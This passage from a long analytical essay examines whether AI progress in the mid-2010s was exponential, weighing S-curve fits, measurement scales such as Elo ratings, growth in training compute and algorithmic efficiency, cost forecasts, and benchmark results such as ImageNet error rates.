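That is optimistic unless the measurements are very good. If estimates of a quantity could be wrong by a factor of two, the gap would not exceed the possible error until the quantity was halfway to its ceiling. Someone who doesn't know the true exponential must also fit one to the data, and the fit hides part of the gap. Modis gives the example of total US oil production since 1859. Until 1951, an exponential fitted the total about as well as an S-curve did, although the total had by then reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling.

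The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Modis got a ceiling of 9 billion people when he fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, but 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as many, when he used data since the time of Christ. He put the uncertainty of the second figure at up to 75% either way, but even the low end of that range, about 440 billion, is far above 9 billion.

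Modis hoped to solve this problem by using the knee, the point where growth begins to seem explosive. In 2006 he looked at population, oil and transistors, and found the knee at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. In 2012 he narrowed the range to between 7% and 13%, and concluded that a trend at its knee could grow at most about 14-fold. This is hard to accept because he had also shown that the knee can be anywhere. He had placed the start of the population explosion in about 1950 in one estimate and in the seventeenth century in another. For transistors, he had to assume when Moore's law would end, which is the kind of thing he was trying to find out.

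Price's forecast for science is a reason for caution when a curve seems to have started to bend. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) reported that the growth of science in the richest countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. He calculated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling. On a logistic curve, growth from 26% to 74% of the ceiling takes that long. With doublings every 10 to 15 years, he expected a "virtual breakdown" of growth between 1980 and 1995, 30 to 45 years after 1950.

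Baker and Powell (2024) describe what happened instead as "global mega-science", a worldwide network of research that is still growing. Price was not entirely wrong, since he allowed in his 1965 paper that developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual rate. But his ceilings applied to individual countries, and science kept growing as it spread to new ones, much as one of Kurzweil's technologies takes over from another when its S-curve flattens.

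So Kurzweil and Gershenfeld could not have settled their disagreement in 2015 by looking at how well an exponential fitted the data, because both would have expected a good fit. To predict when growth would slow, they would have needed to know about particular limits, such as how much companies were willing to spend or how small a transistor could be.

### The choice of scale

Even a perfect exponential depends on the scale of measurement. Walsh pointed out that if intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly. Both scales rank systems in the same order, so someone who calls the growth exponential has to explain why the first scale is the right one. Walsh assumed that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists.

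The choice is easy for transistors or dollars, because twice as many has a clear meaning, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one program to be twice as intelligent as another. Price thought the logarithm might sometimes be the better measure even for countable things. He suggested that going from 100 scientific papers to 200 is about as hard for a researcher as going from one to two. If so, an author whose output doubles every five years is making steady progress rather than accelerating.

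Chess shows how much this matters in AI. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten charted the Elo ratings of chess programs and found that they had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially. He took this as evidence of diminishing returns. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as in Thorstad's chess example, so a program that gains a steady 40 points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent every three years. Progress in the same games is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds.

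Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it is the natural measure for comparing players. Whether it is also the right measure of progress depends on what someone wants to know. A person who wants to win a match cares about the odds of winning, but once the program wins nearly every game, even those stop mattering.

The date on which a system reaches a fixed level doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress. The year a program first beats the world champion is the same whether its progress is plotted in points, odds or logarithms. People can therefore check a forecast that AI will do a particular job by a particular date without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, but they would need to agree on a measure to check Musk's statement that AI was growing at close to an exponential pace.

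## Whether the inputs to AI grew exponentially

The resources that go into AI are easier to measure than its intelligence. Later measurements show that the training compute of leading systems grew exponentially in the mid-2010s, far faster than Moore's law. People in 2015 did not have those measurements, and the trends they could see looked much less dramatic.

### What people could know in 2015

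Chips were still improving exponentially, but more slowly than before. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company was taking about two and a half years, instead of two, to bring out each new generation of smaller transistors. If each generation doubles the number of transistors on a chip, the number grows 16-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold.

The price of computing was also falling more slowly. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cited estimates that it had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter of a century, but only every 10 to 16 years in recent data. Urban's forecast that $1,000 would buy the brain's capacity by 2025 required a thousandfold improvement in ten years, which would take 30 to 48 years at the slower rate. The estimates use data up to early 2017, but anyone in 2015 could have collected most of those prices.

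Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, business planning problems, and machine learning. Where possible, Grace estimated programs' total improvement and subtracted the part due to faster hardware. In most of these fields, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, measured in doublings. So if hardware alone doubled performance every two years, hardware and algorithms together would double it every 12 to 16 months.

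Progress varied widely around the average. Some planning programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while programs in logic competitions gained only 5 to 15% a year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking steeply for decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Grace warned that many of the figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and report the problems that are improving fastest, and developers work hardest on whatever a benchmark measures.

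A well-informed person in 2015 therefore had good evidence that AI's inputs were growing exponentially, at about the pace the computer industry had kept up for decades. None of this evidence made the period look unusual. But the evidence covered only the quality of chips and algorithms, and researchers had also begun to use many more chips.

### Counting the operations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017.

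OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or nearly 10²⁰ operations. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the program used a third of the chips' theoretical speed. For AlexNet this gives

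2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days,

against 0.0054 from counting. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the total growth is 300,000-fold.

The choice of systems affects the result more. OpenAI included only about 15, all fairly well known and heavy users of compute for their time. With so few points, the slope depends a lot on the last ones. Of the systems up to the end of 2015 for which OpenAI published its calculations, the largest was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from Baidu, at about 0.25 to 0.3 petaflop/s-days. That is about 50 times AlexNet's total after a little over three years, or a doubling about every seven months. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. On these figures, the largest total grew more than 6,000-fold in the two years after 2015, growth that nobody writing in 2015 could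 have seen.

Better chips explain only a small part of the total. By OpenAI's calculation, doubling every two years would have produced sevenfold growth over the same period. The remaining factor of more than 40,000 came from using more chips at once, choosing chips better suited to the work and running them for longer. Most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and the largest projects used 10 to 100 in the next two years. Growth was easy at first because it started from AlexNet's two GPUs. Even in 2018, OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million.

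OpenAI later added rougher estimates for systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Earlier booms and slumps in AI hardly show in the data, so the boom of the 2010s differed in at least this respect from those Hanson compared it with. However, the data leave out the expert systems of the 1980s, which did not learn from examples.

### A longer count

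*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. To be included, a system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results and be notable, for reasons such as having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. They plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fitted straight lines. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, compared with every 17 to 29 months before deep learning.

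A gap of about two months in the doubling time may seem small, but it makes an enormous difference over six years:

| What grew | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | 2,400,000-fold |
| Milestone systems, 2012 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 5.7 months | 6,300-fold |
| Record-setting systems, 2009 to 2016 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 7.2 months | 1,000-fold |
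| Milestone systems, 1952 to 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 21.3 months | 10-fold |
| Moore's law | 24 months | 8-fold |

OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth is smaller than the 2.4 million-fold in the table because its data cover little more than five years. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.7-month doubling time is 4.9 to 6.7 months, which implies between 1,700-fold and 26,000-fold growth over six years.

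Most of the disagreement is about what happened after 2017. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Growth may have slowed afterwards, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that large companies began in late 2015, with AlphaGo, to train some systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. A trend line that runs from ordinary systems to these larger ones is steeper than the trend for ordinary systems alone.

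If Sevilla and colleagues are right, late 2015 was a real break, because companies suddenly became willing to spend far more on a single system. That would be better evidence for a special moment than the exponential trend, which had begun several years earlier. But the evidence for a break is thin. They picked out the group of large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

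Their figures for the period up to 2016 don't depend on it. Across twenty systems from 2010 to 2016, they estimate that training compute doubled every 5.3 months, with an interval from 3.9 to 8.5. These systems are famous, and the figures count only each one's final training run, not earlier failed attempts, so they don't measure how much compute a typical researcher used. For leading systems, however, Sevilla and colleagues and OpenAI agree that training compute grew several times as fast in the mid-2010s as it had before 2010.

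### Getting more from each operation

A count of operations doesn't measure how well researchers use them. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set that level at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where its five guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. They then counted the operations needed to train later networks to the same accuracy.

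A network from 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, already needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so a researcher in 2015 with a few spare GPUs could easily have measured rapid progress in algorithms.

The 44-fold figure depends on the baseline, the training method and the task. AlexNet's original training passed over the photographs 90 times, but it had reached almost the same accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how later networks adjusted their weights during training, and this change alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Other tasks gave very different rates. In machine translation, for example, efficiency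 rose 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown then combined compute and efficiency into one quantity, "effective compute". They asked how many more operations the methods of 2012 would have needed, if researchers had simply made the systems larger, to do what the best systems of 2018 could do. For the period up to 2018 they multiplied OpenAI's growth in compute by the gain in efficiency so far:

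300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time of 5.7 months implies growth of 6,300 times over six years, and multiplying that by 25 gives about 160,000, almost 50 times less than the estimate. The calculation also assumes that a gain measured on small image networks applies to systems that use far more compute.

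Hernandez and Brown thought that 25 was probably too low. Their method measures how much less compute an existing ability needs over time, and leaves out the ideas that first made the ability possible. Enlarging DeepMind's Atari network until it could play Go, for instance, might have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

Money grew much more slowly than compute. Hernandez and Brown cite figures of $7 billion for private investment in AI start-ups in 2012 and $40 billion in 2018, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. All these inputs grew roughly exponentially, but "exponential growth" in AI could have meant a doubling time of a few months or of more than two years.

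### Growth that depends on the baseline

An estimate of efficiency compares a new method with an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, November 2025) showed that the choice of the older method can determine whether efficiency appears to grow at all.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The researchers traced most of the remaining gain to one design change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM, the usual language model before 2017, reads text one word at a time.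 The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can process all the words of a passage at once during training.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as many to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the advantage was about 350-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

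Now suppose that a company trains a new Transformer every year, with the same design but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Its engineers invent nothing. If a design's advantage over an older one is proportional to C^a, where C is the compute, and compute grows g-fold each year, the measured efficiency grows each year by a factor of

g^a.

Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year against the LSTM, which corresponds to an a of about 0.35. In their example, the new models also use a refinement that makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. The same models therefore have an a of zero against the ordinary Transformer, so g⁰ is 1 and their efficiency doesn't grow.

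The experiments used small networks, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The experiments also left out most improvements in training data and everything since 2023. But the argument about baselines doesn't depend on those figures, because it holds whenever one method's advantage over another grows with scale.

The 44-fold gain on ImageNet is still real, because networks with new designs did reach AlexNet's accuracy with fewer operations. But the gain is specific to that level of accuracy and that starting point. The efficiency of image networks relative to AlexNet grew exponentially in the mid-2010s, but this does not give a general growth rate for algorithms.

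Frequent measurement reduces the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so a design's advantage is unlikely to change much. Davidson has asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Garfinkel's reversal

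Rapid growth in compute can be read as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019, pointed out that the same data can support the opposite conclusion. People already knew what AI could do, so if getting that far had taken much more compute than they thought, each increase in compute had achieved less than they thought.

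Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of doublings in compute. Compute doubled about 18 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas at the pace of Moore's law it would have doubled fewer than three times. An observer who assumed that AI was keeping pace with Moore's law would therefore have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of more than six. If budgets stopped growing, so that compute doubled only every two years, progress would slow to less than a sixth of its recent speed.

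Growth that is faster than people thought is also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, and people to find the results underwhelming when it did. He noted that people usually draw this pessimistic conclusion when spending grows rapidly in other fields, such as drug research.

Garfinkel mentioned one way to defend the optimistic reading. If some fixed amount of compute were nearly enough for human-level AI, faster growth would reach it sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. He doubted that anyone could argue convincingly for such a threshold. Carey tried several candidates, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Estimates of that amount ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, with a median of about 7 million. Training AlphaGo Zero had already used more than the lowest estimate.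 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, puts the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days. That is close to the median, but the estimates vary so widely that this is very weak evidence of having reached a threshold for human-level AI.

The reversal is a good answer to people such as Urban, who explained AI progress by Moore's law and underestimated how much compute was going into it. It is weaker against someone who judged AI's progress without any belief about compute. It also takes the exponential growth in inputs as given and is only about what people should infer from it. The prediction of a slowdown is separate, because it depends on how long companies could afford that growth.

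### Forecasts that the money would run out

Carey estimated in July 2018 that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including trial runs. Compute was growing about tenfold a year and prices were falling much more slowly, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company that could spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP. Carey reached ten years only by assuming new hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

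Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started from the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. They calculated that if the 3.4-month doubling continued, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 even if compute per dollar doubled every two years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. Chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips might end it sooner.

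The trend had already broken. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. That was only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero used in 2017. Lohn and Musser gave both 2020 figures but still wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. But the 600,000-fold increase they reported since AlexNet works out to a doubling every 4.8 months.

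The growth slowed but did not stop. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the training compute of notable systems of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute rose about a billionfold in less than 13 years, doubling about every five months.

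Carey, like Lohn and Musser, was therefore right that growth of tenfold or more a year could not last. But their forecasts applied only to that rate, and somewhat slower exponential growth remained affordable for much longer. Gershenfeld thought in 2015 that AI's growth was about to bend into an S-curve, but for training compute that prediction was too early.

Most of the growth in compute still comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar rises by 49%. Together these give about 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Spending can't grow this fast indefinitely, since a run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion after five years. Epoch AI thinks the trends will last until 2030.

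Supply may become a limit before then. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Individual companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

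### Compute and algorithms in 2026

Epoch AI describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), however, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many of them far less. That threshold is under a fifth of Grok 4's total from the year before. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish added that some of the models below this level had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

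In 2018 OpenAI could take its numbers from published papers and check most of them with the people who had trained the systems. AI companies now usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. The recent data are less trustworthy in this respect than the measurements for the mid-2010s. If the estimates for Claude were too high, compute at the frontier may have grown by less than fivefold a year.

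Compute can be scarce and valuable even when single training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need it to test new algorithms and serve customers, which helps explain how Anthropic's spending on compute could rise fourfold a year.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are also much higher than those for the 2010s. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores to estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. The 2010s estimate of a 44-fold gain in seven years works out to about 1.7-fold a year. The two estimates use different methods and baselines, so they don't show that algorithms now improve more than three times as fast.

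Kaplan's account describes recent years, and we shouldn't assume that algorithms also dominated in the mid-2010s. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute doubled about 18 times between 2012 and 2018, while algorithmic efficiency doubled fewer than five times. Compute would still have doubled nearly 13 times in those six years at Sevilla and colleagues' slower rate. But Hernandez and Brown also thought that their method left out the ideas that made new abilities possible, and that these might have contributed another hundredfold gain or more. A hundredfold gain would add almost seven doublings to the algorithmic total and bring the two contributions much closer together.

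## Whether AI performance grew exponentially

Training compute grew unusually fast in the mid-2010s, but that doesn't show how fast AI was improving, because each doubling could have produced a large or a tiny gain. People in 2015 could measure performance directly, using yearly contests, published test results and game ratings. Several of these series looked exponential on one reasonable scale and unremarkable on another.

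### Error rates in vision and speech

The best-known series came from the ImageNet contest. A program made five guesses about the main object in each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The table gives the best result in each year, except that for 2012 and 2013 it leaves out slightly better entries that had trained on extra photographs.

| Contest | Error | Accuracy | Fall in error from the year before | Gain in accuracy |
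|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 9% | 2.4 points |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 83.6% | 36% | 9.4 points |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 29% | 4.7 points |
| 2014 | 6.67% | 93.3% | 43% | 5.0 points |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 46% | 3.1 points |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 97.0% | 16% | 0.6 points |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 25% | 0.7 points |

AlexNet's contest entry scored higher than the single network Hernandez and Brown used as their baseline because it averaged the predictions of several networks.

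Between 2010 and 2015 the error fell by a factor of 28.2/3.57, or 7.9. It therefore halved every

5 / log₂(7.9) ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 20 months. A quantity that keeps halving at regular intervals is shrinking exponentially. The yearly percentage fall had even tended to grow, so an enthusiast at the end of 2015 could have called the improvement faster than exponential. It then slowed. Two more years at the old rate would have brought the error down to about 1.6% in 2017, but the winner that year got 2.25%.

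The accuracy column shows a quite different pattern for the same programs. The largest gain came in 2012, and the gain in 2015 was a third as large. Accuracy could never have doubled, since it started at 71.8% and can't exceed 100%. Measured this way, progress in the contest followed an S-curve that was already flattening while excitement about AI was growing.

Both columns are correct, and the better choice depends on the use. Someone who corrects a program's labels by hand cares about the number of mistakes, which had fallen by nearly seven-eighths by 2015. But a person searching a photo collection would hardly notice the difference between 93% and 96% accuracy. For a task that allows only one mistake in a million, the 2015 error rate would still have had to halve 15 times, which would take about 25 years at the contest's pace.

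The winning program of 2015 also made fewer errors than a person who had practised the task. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tested himself on 1,500 of the photographs after practising, and he got 5.1% wrong. The program's result was better on either scale, but only for sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, about 120 of which are breeds of dog.

Speech recognition improved more slowly on its main public test, a set of recorded telephone conversations called Switchboard. Error rates had barely changed for about ten years when Microsoft researchers replaced part of an existing system with a deep network in 2011, which cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015 and Microsoft reached 5.9% in October 2016, about the same as professional transcribers. After the sudden drop in 2011, the error rate halved about every three years through 2016.

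Google reported a faster fall. In May 2015 its executive Sundar Pichai said the company's speech recogniser got 8% of words wrong, down from 23% two years earlier. That is a halving every 16 months, but Google was measuring its own product on its own recordings, which outsiders couldn't check. So even within speech recognition, the error rates available in 2015 implied halving times that differed by a factor of two.

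### Scores in Atari games

DeepMind rated its Atari programs on a scale where 0% means random play and 100% means the score of a professional games tester. Across 57 games, the program from the *Nature* paper of February 2015 scored a median of 79%. By early 2016, DeepMind's best version had reached a median of 172%, so the score had more than doubled in about a year.

Two results are too few to show whether growth was exponential, and a doubled score doesn't mean doubled skill. In some games, a program that never tires can keep collecting points almost indefinitely. This is why the average over the same games, 228% for the first program and 592% for the later one, was much higher than the median. The average rose sharply, but there was no progress in the games that need planning. Both programs scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must fetch keys and open doors before earning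 much.

### Chess and Go ratings

Chess and Go have much longer records than Atari, in ratings that were designed to compare players. The Elo system predicts a result from the difference D between two players' ratings. The stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Dividing this by the opponent's expected score, 1 − E, gives the odds:

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400).

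A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Each doubling of the odds takes 120 points, so a program that gains g points a year doubles its odds against an unchanging opponent every 120/g years.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs from the 1970s onwards. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every 3.2 years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, so their odds doubled every 17 months. Grace's older figure for chess, about 50 points a year, falls between these two rates.

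The chess series doesn't support the idea that the mid-2010s were unusual, because programs had been improving at a similar pace for half a century. One beat the world champion in 1997, long before deep learning was used in computer chess.

Go is the better case. In January 2016 DeepMind's researchers reported in *Nature* that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. By the Elo formula, odds of 494 to 1 correspond to a lead of

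400 × log₁₀(494) ≈ 1,080 points,

which is almost 13 years of progress at the average rate. The figure is rough, since the opponents varied in strength and one more defeat would have lowered it by 120 points. DeepMind also had more hardware and more staff than the hobbyists and small companies that wrote most of the other programs. Still, a jump of this size is nothing like a smooth exponential. It fits Dubhashi and Lappin's description of irregular spurts much better, though it was in the direction that Musk had predicted.

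### How much extra computing bought

Thompson and colleagues also estimated how much computing power each program had used, and did the same for three economically important fields. For weather forecasting, they compared the power of US government computers with the errors in temperature forecasts made three to seven days ahead. For protein folding, they used results from an international contest in predicting protein shapes, and for oil exploration, they used results from BP's offshore exploratory wells.

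| Field | Gain that went with ten times the computing | Share of the variation that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error lower by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power added a fixed amount to performance, so a second equal gain would take a hundred times the original computing power, and a third a thousand times. Thorstad cited this result as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

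Weather forecasts, for example, improved slowly. The average error in forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, a rate that would halve it in about 47 years. Over roughly the same period, the computers behind the forecasts became about 48% more powerful every year, but that exponential growth wasn't apparent from the forecasts alone.

For chess and Go, whether progress was exponential again depends on the scale. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Ten times the computing therefore gives four times the odds, and a hundred times gives sixteen times. Under this power law, exponential growth in computing produces slower exponential growth in the odds. So the chess data fit both linear progress in Elo points and exponential progress in odds. They do show that progress would have been slower on either scale if computing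 had grown more slowly.

It is less certain how much of the improvement computing caused. Better algorithms and faster machines arrived over the same years, so a statistical fit can overstate how much the machines contributed. Grace had attributed only about half of the progress in chess to hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention a recent finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. They answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, and that companies wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it otherwise. This is convincing evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't confirm the percentages in the table.

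The results from the smaller data sets call for more caution. The protein result is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers on the contest disclosed how much computing their systems used. At BP, wells were also getting harder to find, by an estimated 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so the estimates imply a gain of more than 200 percentage points from computing and an even larger loss from scarcer oil. Because these two large effects nearly cancel out, a small error in the estimate of one would greatly change the estimate of the other.

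### One index for the whole field

Once programs approach a perfect score on a test, it is no longer useful for measuring progress, and researchers move on to harder ones. To follow the whole field for longer, Douglas and Verstyuk combined many tests into one index in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), much as a stock market index combines many companies. They used a public database of machine-learning results with 8,858 pairs of a task and a data set. A pair might be recognising objects in ImageNet's photographs or playing a particular Atari game.

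The index rises whenever a new result X beats the previous record X* on one of these pairs. The size of the improvement is

X/X* − 1 for a score that should be high, such as accuracy, and

1 − X/X* for one that should be low, such as an error rate.

For each day, Douglas and Verstyuk averaged the improvements, giving more weight to tests that already had many published results. They multiplied this average by the number of records broken that day and divided by the number of tests added during the past year. The result is the day's growth rate, and the index compounds these rates from 2009, when the database first held 50 tests.

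The index and other benchmark measures, including chess ratings, doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk also counted papers and patents on AI, which doubled only about every ten years over five decades. Patent growth sped up after 2012 and then matched the growth of the benchmarks. The slumps in AI funding during the 1970s and 1990s hardly stood out.

The chess figure is easy to interpret. Dividing the ratings by 400 turns them into logarithms of the odds, so a doubling of the odds every 2.5 to 3 years corresponds to a gain of 40 to 48 Elo points a year. A doubling of the combined index is harder to interpret. Its two formulas count the ImageNet improvement from 2014 to 2015 as 3.3% if the database lists accuracy and as 46% if it lists the error rate, so the same improvement can move the index 14 times as much depending on which measure is listed.

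The index also measures how busy researchers are. If twice as many teams break twice as many records by the same margin, the index grows faster, even if no single system is more capable than it would otherwise have been. This makes it a reasonable measure of a research field's output, but not of how close AI has come to human abilities.

To explain the growth rates, Douglas and Verstyuk borrowed an equation that economists use for factories and whole economies:

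Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

Here Y is the field's output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of people doing the work, and A productivity. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on computing power. If computing power doubles and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 2^α.

They estimated α from workers' share of income, not from the AI data. In a competitive market, that share should equal 1 − α. Workers at American research and development companies received about 80% of income in 2017, so α is about 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the economy as a whole. With α at 0.20, computing must double five times for output to double. If computing doubles every two years, that takes ten years, which matches the data on papers and patents.

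This simple version of the calculation assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. If it grows by 2% a year, output doubles in about eight years instead of ten. The estimate of α also comes from one industry in one year, and that industry includes a lot of research unrelated to AI. Still, the calculation gives a plausible reason why a field's output would grow several times more slowly than its computing power, rather than following Moore's law directly.

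The equation explains the faster growth of the benchmarks only if computing for AI also grew faster. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI's share of all computing was constant, but they doubted this. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If K instead doubled every six months, roughly as training compute did, an α of 0.20 would make output double every 2.5 years, close to the rate of the benchmarks. That agreement is suggestive, but the training compute of a few famous systems is not the same as all the computing power that AI researchers use.

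Their series are short, with 14 yearly values for the combined index, 12 for ImageNet and 9 for language modelling, and each year's value depends heavily on the one before. With so few points, an exponential can fit well by chance. Most of the points are also from after 2015. Somebody writing in 2015 could have calculated only six or seven values of the index, too few to tell an exponential from a straight line.

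### Whether researchers felt an acceleration

Experts may notice a change of pace in their field before anyone measures it. Starting in 2012, Hanson informally asked AI experts he met how far their subfield had come in the previous twenty years and whether progress had sped up. Only one of about a dozen reported any acceleration, and that person worked in the subfield that had progressed most slowly.

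Four years later, in mid-2016, a survey by Grace and colleagues got a very different answer. They surveyed researchers who had presented work at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. 67% said that progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said that it had been faster in the first half.

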